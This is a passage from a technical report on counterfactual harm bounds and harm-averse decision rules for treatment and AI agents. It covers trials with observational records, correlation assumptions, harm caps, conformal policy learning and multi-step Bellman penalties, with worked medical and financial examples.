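Adding one term from each line gives four possible sums, which are the four terms of the upper bound. The lower bound is derived the same way.

The derivation also explains why the records help only when choices are confounded, meaning that the factors behind people's choices also affect their outcomes. If those factors did not affect outcomes, both groups would have the same p0 and p1, and splitting them would not narrow the bound. Confounding usually makes such records misleading, but here it makes them useful, because people's choices give information about hidden factors that the trial averages over.

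Mueller and Pearl illustrate this with a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. The trial finds practically identical results for women and men, but the records differ:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive in the trial without the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Survive in the trial with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Choose the drug when free to | 70% | 70% |
| Survive among those who chose it | 27% | 70% |
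| Survive among those who avoided it | 70% | 70% |
| Harm, from the trial alone | 0 to 0.21 | 0 to 0.21 |
| Harm, with the records | 0 | 0.21 |
| λ*, from the trial alone | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| λ*, with the records | no limit | 1.33 |

The last two rows can be worked out by subtraction. Men who avoided the drug and survived make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. They account for every man who would live without the drug, so the men who chose it would all have died without it. The same calculation for survival on the drug shows that the men who avoided it would all have died on it. Since 70% of them lived, the harm is 0.21. The drug harms none of the women, because those who avoided it would all have survived on it and those who chose it would all have died without it.

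The records change a worst-case agent's decision about women. On the trial evidence alone, an agent with λ = 2 would have refused them the drug, but with the records it gives the drug to all of them. Its decision about men stays the same, because it had assumed from the start the 21% figure that Mueller and Pearl present as the alarming discovery.

Sarvet and Stensrud add that the records show the drug harms only men who would choose to avoid it. An agent that lets each man choose therefore harms none of them, and 70% survive, compared with 49% if it treats them all. Letting women choose is a mistake, because only 39.9% of them survive when they do.

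Real data will rarely be this informative. Sarvet and Stensrud cite a result from Dawid and Senn's *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) showing that trials and records together determine the harm exactly only if, among choosers and among avoiders separately, one of the two actions has a certain outcome. Mueller and Pearl's patients meet this condition because each group would certainly have died under the action it did not choose, except the women who avoided the drug, who would certainly have survived on it. If instead 40% of the women who chose the drug and 60% of those who avoided it had survived, the upper bound would be 0.121 and λ* about 2.3, still a clear improvement on 1.33.

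The method also requires the trial and the records to describe the same population, and each person's outcome to be the same whether they chose the treatment or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl concede that clinicians rarely rely on this. Taking part in a study creates fears and expectations, and trials recruit by strict health criteria. The data allow a partial check, since the shares found by subtraction cannot be negative or larger than the group. The men's figures barely pass this check. If only 20% of the untreated men in the trial had survived, the two sources would contradict each other. A cleaner design is to ask trial participants which option they would choose and then randomize them, so that one study supplies all the data needed.

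### Assuming that the action never hurts

Under monotonicity, the "no harm" assumption, λ* has no upper limit for any action with a positive gain. More generally, Koch and Imai (2026) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that, with two outcomes and monotonicity, trials identify the expected value of every loss that depends on both potential outcomes. If there are also only two actions, each such loss ranks policies exactly as some ordinary loss on actual outcomes does. The harm-penalized objective, for example, becomes expected utility and no longer depends on λ.

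Data can refute monotonicity by showing that the lower bound on harm is above zero. A trial alone does this when the action lowers the survival rate. A trial with a covariate does it when the action lowers survival in any one group, as treatment 2 does among the allergic. When records of people's choices are also available, Mueller and Pearl's test checks whether the overall survival rate in the records lies between the two trial rates. The test refutes monotonicity for the men, whose recorded rate of 70% is outside the range of their trial rates, but not for the women, whose recorded rate of 39.9% lies between 21% and 48.9%.

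A treatment can pass this check and still violate monotonicity. Without the allergy test, treatment 2 passes because it raises survival from 50% to 80%. An agent that assumed monotonicity for both treatments would be indifferent between them at every λ, and could kill one in ten patients, each of whom would have lived without treatment. The assumption therefore needs strong support from outside the data.

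### Assuming that the same people tend to do well

A weaker assumption is that people who would do well under the default are at least as likely as others to do well under the action. The share who live under both is then at least p0 × p1, which caps harm at

h ≤ p0 × (1 − p1).

In the running example, the cap for either treatment is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, half the original bound, and λ* doubles to 3. Wu, Ding and colleagues call the assumption generally mild in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), because a patient's underlying health affects her prospects both with and without treatment.

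It also turns the agent's decision rule into a familiar one. Dividing the gain by the cap gives

λ* = (p1 − p0) / (p0 × (1 − p1)) = [p1 × (1 − p0)] / [p0 × (1 − p1)] − 1,

and the fraction in the last expression is the odds ratio, the factor by which the action multiplies the odds of success. Under the trial evidence alone, the action had to multiply the success rate or divide the failure rate by 1 + λ. Now it only has to multiply the odds by 1 + λ. Each treatment raises the odds of survival from 1:1 to 4:1, hence λ* = 3.

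A designer who knows more can set a floor on the correlation ρ between the two outcomes. Wu and colleagues show that harm depends on ρ along a straight line:

h = p0 × (1 − p1) − ρ × √(p0 × (1 − p0) × p1 × (1 − p1)).

For the two treatments, this is 0.1 − 0.2ρ. The survival rates limit ρ to between −0.5 and 0.5. The harm is 0.2 at ρ = −0.5 and 0 at ρ = 0.5, as before.

| Floor on ρ | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
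|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper harm bound | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| λ* | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no limit |

A ceiling on ρ raises the lower bound on harm. If experts are sure that ρ is at most 0.25, harm is at least 0.05 even though the treatment raises average survival. This does not change the worst-case agent's choice, but it shows that no further evidence could justify treatment when λ is above 6.

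Wu and colleagues discuss the sepsis drug Xigris, which shows that mild assumptions may not be enough to justify using a drug. In a trial of 1,690 patients it cut 28-day mortality by 6 percentage points from 31%, and US regulators approved it in 2001. By the formulas above, λ* is 0.24 on the trial evidence and only 0.35 with non-negative correlation. An agent with λ = 1 would still need to know that the correlation was at least 0.56 before using the drug. The manufacturer withdrew Xigris in 2011 after further evidence, so the agent's caution looks reasonable here. But by the same calculation, the agent would reject any drug with a similar effect on mortality.

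Non-negative correlation may not be a mild assumption, because exceptions are easy to imagine. For example, a vigorous immune system could both fight off a disease and overreact to the drug. The men in Mueller and Pearl's example are another exception, since the assumption would cap their harm at 0.107 but the records put it at 0.21. Liang and Wu object that no trial can test such assumptions, and that choosing a range for the correlation is hard without good background knowledge. The designer should at least make the assumption within groups, after using every available covariate, so that the bound depends less on it.

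### How much correlation the $10 trade needs

For Alice's investment, a modest assumption about correlation is nearly worthless. Her return with and without the trade has a standard deviation of $100. If the two returns are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the gain from the trade has a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of 100 × √(2 − 2ρ), and the earlier formula for normal outcomes gives:

| Floor on ρ | Upper harm bound | λ* |
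|---|---|---|
| −1 | $74.89 | 0.134 |
| 0 | $51.56 | 0.194 |
| 0.9 | $13.29 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | $2.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | $0 | no limit |

Ruling out every negative correlation barely changes λ*. An agent with λ = 10 accepts the trade only if it knows the correlation is above about 0.994. The gain is small compared with the ordinary variation in returns, so even a slight mismatch between the two returns produces losses about as large as the gain.

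Joint normality does some of the work here. Without it, a bound is still available from a simple identity. Write G for one person's gain. Her loss, counting gains as zero, is (|G| − G)/2. The average of |G| is at most the square root of the average of G², so

harm ≤ (√(s² + D²) − D) / 2,

where s is the standard deviation of the gain. At a correlation of 0.99 this gives $3.66 instead of $2.00, and guarantees a λ* of only 2.7.

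For normal outcomes, the last row of the table corresponds to rank preservation, the equal-ranks pairing that puts harm at its lower bound. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) states this condition using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares people in pairs. In the earlier example of remaining years of life, assuming rank preservation reduces the upper bound from 1.4 years to 0.2 and raises λ* from 0.71 to 5. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls rank preservation the continuous analogue of monotonicity. Unlike monotonicity, however, it does not rule out harm, since the bottom fifth of patients in that example keep their rank and still lose a year.

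Trials cannot test rank preservation, and there are reasons to doubt it. The usual version assumes that the outcome rises or falls steadily with a single hidden factor. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, consider this highly unrealistic for a disease like cancer, which has many hidden causes. In simulations in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026), methods with a built-in assumption of this kind predicted counterfactuals about as well as methods without one when the true mechanism was monotone, but did increasingly worse by comparison as the mechanism departed from monotonicity.

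### Smoothness and the jump at the default

A smoothness assumption may not rule out the most harmful model, even if that model seems contrived. Melnychuk and colleagues studied the related question of what outcome to expect for a patient on one treatment, given her outcome on the other. They let the outcome depend on two or more hidden traits and found that, however smooth they required this dependence to be, the answer could be almost anything in the range of possible outcomes. Limiting the curvature of the level sets, the sets of hidden traits that lead to the same outcome, does narrow the answer. But even at zero curvature, the range still includes the outcome at the patient's reversed rank (the 10th percentile for a patient at the 90th).

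This last result implies, by an argument derived here, that curvature limits do not lower the upper harm bound. If the two outcome distributions are smooth, so is the rank-reversing model M*, whose only hidden trait is a person's rank. Adding a second hidden trait that has no effect makes the model's level sets straight lines, which have zero curvature. M* therefore satisfies every curvature limit, and neither H⁺(a) nor λ* changes. Curvature limits do help with questions about one patient whose outcome is known, but the average harm is already bounded without them.

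Assumptions that restrict how outcomes vary with hidden traits also don't affect the jump at the default, the large penalty that the agent attaches to even a one-cent trade or a tiny dose. The jump arises because nothing restricts how one person's outcome varies with the action. A fixed floor on the correlation shrinks the jump without removing it. At ρ = 0.99, the worst-case harm of a trade that adds almost nothing falls from about $80 to $5.64.

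What removes it is a limit on how fast each person's outcome can change. *Unconfoundedness as an Information Constraint* (2026) uses a Lipschitz condition of this type, with one limit for everybody, which still allows people to respond differently and along curved paths. Suppose that moving a distance d from the default changes nobody's utility by more than L × d. By the identity above,

harm ≤ (L × d − D) / 2,

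which shrinks to zero as the action approaches the default. If the average gain is g per unit of distance, then λ* is at least 2g/(L − g), however small the step. Say that each milligram of a drug improves symptoms by 1 point on average, and that no patient's symptoms move by more than 3 points per milligram in either direction. Then λ* is at least 1 at every dose, and an agent with λ below 1 can prescribe a small dose where it would otherwise have prescribed nothing.

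The limit has to apply to individuals. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) assumes only that average outcomes change gradually, which is a weaker condition. Averages can stay the same while half of the patients swap outcomes with the other half, so this condition does not remove the jump. A trial can show that a proposed L is too small, but not that it is large enough. If some quantile of the outcome moves by more than L × d between two doses, some patient's outcome must also have moved by more than L × d.

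### Knowing the mechanism

In the original example of Richens and colleagues, the assistant needs none of these assumptions because the terms of the trade specify that Alice will get her own return plus $10. The correlation is therefore exactly 1, and the harm is zero.

Partial knowledge of this kind can break a tie that a general assumption leaves in place. On the trial evidence, both treatments have a bound of 0.2, and assuming non-negative correlation lowers both to 0.1. Suppose pharmacologists establish that treatment 1 either cures the disease or has no effect. This is monotonicity again, but for only one drug and with a reason to believe it. Treatment 1's bound falls to zero while treatment 2's does not, so the agent chooses treatment 1 at every positive λ, as it would with the full causal model.

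The agent then relies on the assumed mechanism being correct, and the $10 trade shows that even a small error can change its decision. If the trade slightly disturbed the market, so that the two returns had a correlation of 0.99, λ* would drop from no limit to 5.0. An assistant with λ = 10 that still assumed no disturbance would keep making the trade, even though its objective would reject the trade under the true model.

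## Setting the harm weight and learning the rule from data

After narrowing the harm bound as far as the evidence allows, a designer must still choose the harm weight λ and estimate the rule from a finite number of records. Richens and colleagues used weights of 10 and 100 in their study of drug doses, but those are far too large for the worst-case objective.

### Why the weights in the dose study do not carry over

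Richens and colleagues took their model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five randomized trials with about 1,600 patients. The outcome is the improvement in a patient's score on a 30-item symptom scale. The average improvement over placebo peaks at 10.4 points. The table shows the published doses for λ = 0 and λ = 100 beside figures calculated by putting the parameters from Richens and colleagues' appendix into their harm formula.

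| λ | Best dose (mg a day) | Average gain (points) | Expected harm (points) | Effect given up | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3 | 10.40 | 0.0053 | – | – |
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.39 | 0.0035 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 100 | 17.3 | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 0.9% | 78% |
| about 320 | 16.3 | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 2% | 90% |

The trade-off that Richens and colleagues highlight, 90% less harm for 2% less effect, corresponds to the last row, not to the dose the agent picks at λ = 100.

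They defend a large λ because medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. But λ = 100 barely changes the dose, only because the expected harm is tiny. At 19.3 mg, the gain is about 2,000 times the harm, so λ would have to reach about 2,000, 20 times higher, to make the agent withhold that dose.

The harm is this small for two reasons. First, the noise unrelated to the dose cancels out of the comparison, which leaves only the spread in the drug's own effect, a standard deviation of about 4 points at 19.3 mg. The published figures are therefore optimistic, but contrary to the earlier account of Theorem 5, they are not the lower harm bound, because pairing patients by equal ranks would make the spread smaller still. Second, the random effects in Crippa and Orsini's model describe differences between trials, not between patients. The harm figure in effect measures how far a whole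 trial's average might fall below placebo, which is a poor guide to how many patients the drug makes worse.

The upper harm bound has to allow for all the variation between patients. Within each dose group, patients' improvements had a standard deviation of between 18 and 29 points, or 23.4 pooled over all the groups. Assume normal outcomes with this spread at every dose. Under reversed ranks, the gain at 19.3 mg has a mean of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 46.8, and the normal formula gives an upper harm bound of 13.9 points. That is about 2,600 times the published harm, and λ* drops from about 2,000 to 0.75. (The smallest and largest spreads in the trials would give 1.04 and 0.58.)

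A worst-case agent therefore prescribes nothing at a weight of 10 or 100, and the full 19.3 mg at any weight below 0.75. It never prescribes a dose in between, because when the spread is the same at every dose, the upper bound on harm falls as the average gain rises, so the most effective dose also has the lowest worst-case harm.

The mismatch is equally clear with two outcomes. At λ = 100, an action must multiply the success rate by 101 or divide the failure rate by 101. If half of the patients survive untreated, a treatment would have to raise survival to at least 99.5%.

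A better starting point is the break-even rule. The designer can collect past decisions that experts agree about, calculate λ* for each, and look for a λ that permits the acceptable decisions and blocks the others. The designer must calculate λ* from the same kind of evidence the agent will have, because a weight that suits a narrow bound will forbid nearly everything under a wide one. If no λ separates the two sets of decisions, the experts are probably relying on knowledge of the mechanism that the bound leaves out.

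### A penalty or a cap

People often find it easier to say how much harm they would tolerate than to name an exchange rate. A designer can therefore replace the penalty with a cap, maximizing expected utility subject to a worst-case harm of at most α. For a rule that treats a fraction π(x) of each group x, this means maximizing the average of π(x) × D(x) while keeping the average of π(x) × H⁺(x) at or below α.

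The solution is to treat groups in descending order of their break-even weights, D(x)/H⁺(x), until the cap is used up. Any other plan uses some of the permitted harm on a group with less gain per unit of harm, so shifting that harm to a group with more would raise the total gain. A penalized agent would therefore make the same choices if λ were set to the break-even weight λ* of the last group treated. Ben-Michael and colleagues start from a counterfactual utility and present it as the Lagrangian form of a limit on the share of patients harmed.

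Economists call such a λ a shadow price, here the expected utility gained by relaxing the cap by one unit of harm. The four patient groups of Scauda and colleagues show how it moves. Suppose that each group makes up a quarter of the population and that only the trial evidence is available:

| Cap on worst-case harm | Group that starts to switch | Total gain at the top of the range | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
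| 0 to 1.25% | Group 2, on treatment 0 | 0.10 | 8.0 |
| 1.25% to 2.5% | Group 2, on treatment 1 | 0.175 | 6.0 |
| 2.5% to 6.25% | Group 1, on treatment 0 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 6.25% to 11.25% | Group 1, on treatment 2 | 0.41 | 2.3 |
| above 11.25% | none left | 0.41 | 0 |

With a cap of 5%, for example, permitting one more percentage point of harm would raise the success rate by 3.3 points.

The two methods agree for a given population but give different results when the population changes. Under a cap of 2.5%, the agent in the table switches nobody in group 1. At a hospital with only group 1 patients, half on treatment 0 and half on treatment 2, the same cap lets the agent switch a third of those on treatment 0. So under a cap, whether a patient gets the better treatment depends on who else is at the hospital, while under a penalty it depends only on the gain and bound for the patient's own group.

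A cap that isn't reached has no effect on the agent's choices. With a cap of 12%, for example, λ is zero and the agent switches every group that gains anything on average, however much harm comes with the gain, so the benefit-to-harm guarantee disappears. A penalty limits harm only in proportion to benefit, so it doesn't limit the total. At λ = 2, the agent would switch all four groups, with a possible harm of 11.25%. A designer who wants to limit both total harm and harm relative to benefit can combine a cap with a penalty. The agent then switches a group only if its λ* is at least the chosen harm weight and at least the shadow price of the cap.

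### A cap that holds with limited data

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, gave an early method for learning a rule under a cap. They derived an upper bound on the share of people a rule harms, then searched for the highest-utility rule whose estimated bound was within the cap. They proved that the learned rule approaches the best one as data accumulate. Their method assumes that a person's two outcomes are not negatively correlated once her recorded characteristics are known. The learned rule can exceed the cap if this assumption is false or if there are too few data for good estimates.

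Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, need neither the assumption nor good estimates. In a trial that assigns the treatment to half of the participants at random, with success or failure as the outcome, their method works as follows:

1. Use some of the records to predict success rates with and without the treatment, and rank people by their estimated break-even weight.
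2. In the remaining records, mark everyone who might be a case of harm. These are the treated people who did badly and the untreated people who did well.
3. Keep only the records from the arm that gives the tighter bound for that kind of person: treated people where 1 − p1 looks smaller than p0, and untreated people elsewhere.
4. For a new person, count the marked records that rank at least as high as hers, and add one. Divide by the number of records kept, plus one. Treat her if the result is at most α and her predicted gain is positive.

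With 199 records kept and a cap of 2.5%, the agent treats a new person if no more than four marked records rank at least as high as she does, since counting her as well gives at most 5/200, or 2.5%. This fraction is roughly the worst-case harm of treating everyone who ranks at least that high. Formally, it is a p-value for the hypothesis that the treatment would harm her. The method is a form of conformal inference, which compares a new case with past cases and assumes only that they all come from the same population.

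The probability that the agent treats the next person and harms her is guaranteed to be at most α, for any number of records and however bad the predictions in the first step are. Poor predictions reduce the average benefit, because the agent uses up its permitted harm on the wrong people. If the predictions become accurate as data accumulate, the rule's expected utility approaches the best that any rule can achieve under the worst-case cap.

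The probability is an average over new people and over possible trials, so the harm could be concentrated in one subgroup. Jin and Egami suggest repeating the calculation within any subgroup that needs its own protection. If treatment wasn't randomized, they have to estimate each person's chance of receiving it. The guarantee then holds only in the limit of many records and if either the model of who gets treated or the model of outcomes is right.

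Their simulations used 500 to 2,000 records, a cap of 10% and the most harmful coupling. The conformal rule stayed at or below the cap in all four settings. The method of Li and colleagues and a rule that treated the estimated bounds as correct both went well above it. The comparison puts the method of Li and colleagues at a disadvantage, since the simulated outcomes violate its correlation assumption by construction. It shows how the method performs when that assumption is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the assumption is wrong.

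Jin and Egami also applied the method to an experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The control group had a neutral conversation with the chatbot. Success meant a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards, and harm meant that a person would have reached such a score after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. With a cap of 2.5%, the results for the 667 people in the test set were:

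| Rule | People treated | Estimated success rate | Estimated upper harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Conformal rule | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Treat everybody | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |

The averages alone would put the bound for treating everybody at 10%, so the treatment was acceptable mainly because of the participants' recorded characteristics. Treating the last 62 people would add 2.0 points of success and 1.4 points of possible harm, a success-to-harm ratio of about 1.4. A penalized agent would therefore have left them out, as a group, at any λ above roughly 1.4. These figures are rough, and the 3.9% has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the data do not firmly establish that treating everybody would break the cap.

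*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a related conformal technique for systems that advise a human decision-maker. The technique caps the harm itself under a monotonicity assumption about counterfactual outcomes. Under a different assumption, about interventional outcomes, it caps an upper bound on the harm, so it allows the system fewer settings.

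### Learning the penalized rule step by step

A designer who prefers a fixed λ can use Ben-Michael and colleagues' procedure, which learns a rule from a trial or from ordinary records. With ordinary records, the designer must assume that the recorded characteristics account for who received the treatment, and that every kind of patient had some chance of either option.

Their procedure starts by fitting models of each patient's success rates, p0(x) and p1(x), and of her chance of receiving the treatment. From these it computes an adjusted outcome for each patient under each action. Under the treatment this is

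Γ1 = p1(x) + (Y − p1(x)) / (chance of treatment) if the patient received it, and Γ1 = p1(x) if she did not.

Γ0 has the same form for the default. A single adjusted outcome can be implausible, or even negative, but the average of the adjusted outcomes is correct if either the outcome model or the treatment model is correct. Each patient's predictions come from models fitted to other patients, to limit bias from overfitting.

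The next step is to classify which side of the harm bound applies to each patient. If p0(x) + p1(x) is below 1, the bound is p0(x), and otherwise it is 1 − p1(x). Substituting the adjusted outcomes into D − λ × H⁺ then gives an estimated value for treating the patient:

- where the bound is p0(x): Γ1 − (1 + λ) × Γ0
- where the bound is 1 − p1(x): (1 + λ) × Γ1 − Γ0 − λ

The last step is to search the permitted rules, such as cutoffs on a risk score or small decision trees, for the one with the highest total value over the patients it treats. This is a weighted classification problem, which standard software can solve. The sign of each patient's value determines whether the rule should treat them, and its size is the value lost if the rule gets that decision wrong.

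For example, suppose λ = 1 and a patient in a balanced trial has predicted success rates of 0.6 untreated and 0.8 treated. The bound is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the gain is 0.2, so she is at break-even. If she received the treatment and died, Γ1 is 0.8 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.8 and her value is −3.2. If she survived, Γ1 is 1.2 and her value is 0.8. Four in five treated patients like her survive, so the values average to zero, which matches the break-even result. The individual values are noisy, and a larger λ makes them noisier.

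Misclassifying which side of the bound applies to a patient does limited damage, because the two formulas differ by λ × (p0(x) + p1(x) − 1), which is close to zero for the patients who are hard to classify. A mistake also selects the larger of the two candidate bounds, so it can only make the rule too cautious.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned rule can fall short of the best permitted rule, measured by the worst-case objective. The limit adds up several sources of error. One reflects the flexibility of the permitted rules, because a flexible rule can fit noise; it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of patients, and is larger when some patients had little chance of one of the options. Another is the error of the outcome model multiplied by the error of the treatment model, which is small if either is small. There is also the cost of misclassifying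 the bound, multiplied by λ, and an allowance for an unlucky sample. (The printed theorem multiplies the misclassification cost by the gain weight minus the loss weight, which is negative here. The size of that difference, λ, is what the bound needs.)

### The heart-catheter study

In their study of right heart catheterization, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the procedure raised mortality by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. They fixed the gain weight at 1 and varied the loss weight from 0.5 to 2, so λ ranged from −0.5 to 1. A negative λ means that failing to save a patient counts as worse than killing one. At that end of the range, the rule gave the procedure to almost all patients without a do-not-resuscitate order, even though the procedure raises mortality on average.

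The set of permitted rules mattered as well as λ. Among patients without such an order, the estimated effect was beneficial for those with less than a 50% chance of surviving two months and for those with more than an 80% chance. A rule with a single cutoff cannot select only these two groups, so the equal-weight rule stopped at 50%. The second set of rules could use ten clinical variables in a three-level decision tree.

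Across these trees, reducing the possible harm meant increasing the possible missed benefit. A rule that gives nearly everybody the procedure could harm up to 30% of patients, while the most cautious rule could fail to save up to 25%. The two figures are consistent because harm minus benefit must equal the average rise in mortality, about 5 points. Both are worst cases rather than estimates of what happens to patients, and both are valid only if the records capture why doctors chose the procedure. If doctors used it on patients who were sicker in ways nobody recorded, the estimated 4.5-point rise in mortality would be too high, and the 30% could be too.

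### Sampling error and structural width

The catheter study has two kinds of uncertainty. The standard error of 1.2 points is sampling error, which would halve with four times as many patients. The possible harm from treating everybody ranges from 4.5% to 30%, and this width is structural, so more patients would not narrow it.

A cautious agent needs to allow for both. One way is to require that the lower confidence limit of D − λ × H⁺ be above zero. The table applies this to treatment 1 or 2 in the running example, with a one-sided 95% limit and observed survival rates that happen to equal the true 50% and 80%:

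| λ | Estimated D − λ × H⁺ | Patients needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | about 13 |
| 1 | 0.10 | about 240 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | about 7,900 |
| 2 | −0.10 | no number is enough |

When the harm weight is below the break-even value of 1.5, a refusal may occur only because the trial was too small. A larger trial cannot help if the weight is above 1.5, and the designer needs another way to narrow the bound.

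Ben-Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with 100 to 10,000 patients. For a rule that minimizes the largest possible regret, the true shortfall from the best decision fell at first as the sample grew. It then levelled off when gains and losses had unequal weights, but kept falling when the weights were equal.

Many proposals for cautious AI address only sampling error. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) considers a system that holds many theories of the world and weighs them by how well they fit the data. The system rejects an action if a plausible but pessimistic theory makes harm too likely. This resembles the worst-case objective, but the paper's theories make different predictions about what the system will observe, so false pessimistic theories lose plausibility as evidence accumulates and the system can become less cautious.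 Compatible causal models, by contrast, all give the same probability to every trial result. By Bayes' rule, no number of trials changes their relative plausibility, so a Bayesian agent's view of the harm would continue to depend on its prior.

### Estimating the upper bound

Inserting each group's estimated survival rates into min(p0, 1 − p1) and averaging the results tends to understate H⁺, because the minimum takes the lower of two noisy estimates, which is often low by chance. Suppose that 20% of a group survive untreated and 20% die on the treatment, so the true bound is 0.2. With 25 patients in each arm, each estimate has a standard error of 0.08, and the smaller of the two estimates is about 0.155 on average. Dividing the same patients into finer groups lowers the estimated bound further, even when the groups don't really differ, so an agent that relied on these estimates would be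 less cautious where it had less data.

The remedy is to use one set of patients to decide which side of the bound applies and another to measure the outcomes. In the earlier blood test example, half of the patients have a 90% chance of recovering untreated and the other half have a 10% chance. The estimate for the first half is the death rate on the treatment, 4%, and the estimate for the second is the survival rate without treatment, 10%. The average is 0.07. With 500 patients per arm in each half, its standard error is 0.008, so the upper 95% limit is about 0.083. Using that limit lowers λ* for treating everyone from 4.3 to 3.6.

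Any division of patients into the two classes gives a valid upper bound, so sorting them badly makes the estimate too high rather than too low. Using the death rate on treatment for both halves would give 0.20, and assigning each half to the wrong class would give 0.63. Kallus's estimator has this property too, so his bounds remain valid, though loose, when the models behind them are partly wrong. Liang and Wu's partitioning method does not need a correct outcome model, and they extend their estimated interval to obtain a conservative confidence interval for the share of patients harmed. Jin and Egami estimated the 3.9% and 2.5% in the chatbot study in the same way.

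### Signs that a fitted rule has gone wrong

Several checks can reveal a badly chosen weight or a badly estimated bound before anybody uses the rule:

- The rule leaves almost everyone on the default. If most of these people would gain on average, the designer should compare λ with D/H⁺ and D/H⁻. Better covariates may help if λ lies between the two, but not if it lies above both.
- The choice flips with the default. The designer can fit the rule twice, once with each action as the default, and count the people whose treatment changes. For them the label "default" is making the decision, and if they are the majority, the choice of default needs a better defence than convenience.
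- The upper bound keeps falling as the groups get finer, but rises again on patients whom the fitting did not use. This is the downward bias of the noisy minimum. An upper bound below p0 − p1, the least harm that the averages allow, is a sure sign of an error.
- A few patients dominate the fit. Someone who had a 2% chance of the treatment and received it has her prediction error multiplied by 50, and λ can multiply it further. If dropping a handful of such records changes the rule, the data contain too little information about that kind of patient.
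- A small change in λ moves a large group from one action to another. In the dose example, going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes every patient from 19.3 mg to nothing. The optimization is working correctly in such a case, but nobody can defend a weight to that precision, so people should make the decision directly.

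## Agents that act over many steps

A doctor treating a chronic illness makes a series of choices, and each one affects the patient's condition at the next. The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process. At each step, the process is in a state s, such as the patient's current condition, and the agent takes an action a. The process then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | a, s) and yields a reward R(a, s, s′), here the patient's utility for that step. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, but the examples below omit it.

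### A harm penalty at every step

Richens and colleagues sketch how to apply their objective to such a process. Their example is an agent that learns to treat major depression, with the standard treatment for each kind of patient as the default. Agents of this type often rely on a Bellman equation, which splits the long-run value Q of an action into the reward for this step and the value of everything that follows. The harm-averse version subtracts a penalty at each step:

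Q(a, s; M) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × [R(a, s, s′) − λ × h(a, s, s′; M) + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(a′, s′; M)],

summing over s′ outside the bracket and over a′ inside it. The harm of a step compares its reward with the reward the default would have brought from the same state:

h(a, s, s′; M) = Σ P(S′(ā) = s* | a, s, s′; M) × max{0, R(ā, s, s*) − R(a, s, s′)}, summing over s*.

When nobody knows the causal model, the designer can replace each step's expected harm with its upper bound H⁺(a, s). The integral formula gives this bound from the distributions of the step's reward under a and under the default, both starting from s. The equation becomes

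Q⁺(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × [R(a, s, s′) + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q⁺(a′, s′)] − λ × H⁺(a, s).

This is also the worst case for the whole summed objective, by an argument derived in this report. All compatible models share the same transition probabilities, so the agent visits any given state as often in one model as in another. The total penalty is therefore largest when the harm is largest in every state, which happens in a model that reverses ranks against the default in every state. The agent can subtract λ × H⁺(a, s) from each reward and then solve an ordinary decision process, so it needs no new learning method.

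### Losses that cancel and losses that come later

Adding up the penalties for each step can overstate the harm of a whole course of action. Suppose an untreated patient has a utility of 1 in each of two months. A two-month treatment that she cannot stop early gives her one month worth 0 and one worth 2, in either order with equal probability. Her total is 2 with or without treatment, so the treatment as a whole does no harm. But each month has a one-half chance of a loss of 1 compared with no treatment, so the expected monthly harms add up to 1. If the treatment also brought a small benefit, an agent that summed monthly harms would still reject it at any substantial λ.

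The overstatement can depend on how finely the designer divides time. The upper harm bound for Alice's $10 trade was $74.89. Suppose her return arrives in twelve independent monthly parts with the same yearly mean and standard deviation, and the trade adds 83 cents to each. The bound is then about $22.60 per month, or $271 over the year. The break-even weight λ* falls from 0.134 to 0.037, although nothing has changed over the year as a whole. The most harmful model is the same in both calculations. In that model, gains in some months offset most of the losses in others, but the monthly sum doesn't account for this.

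The equation can also assign zero harm to a harmful action. Suppose a drug has no effect on a patient's utility in the first month. In the second month, her utility is 3 or 0 with equal probability, and by then nothing can change the result. Without the drug, it would have been 1. The first month's harm is zero because the rewards are equal with and without the drug. The second month's harm is zero because the default, starting from her new condition, would bring the same reward. The agent therefore gives the drug at every λ. Over the two months, half of the patients lose 1 and half gain 2, so the benefit is only twice the harm. Richens and colleagues claim that their equation makes the agent avoid actions with a benefit-to-harm ratio below 1 + λ, but at λ = 9, where that threshold is 10, this agent accepts a ratio of 2.

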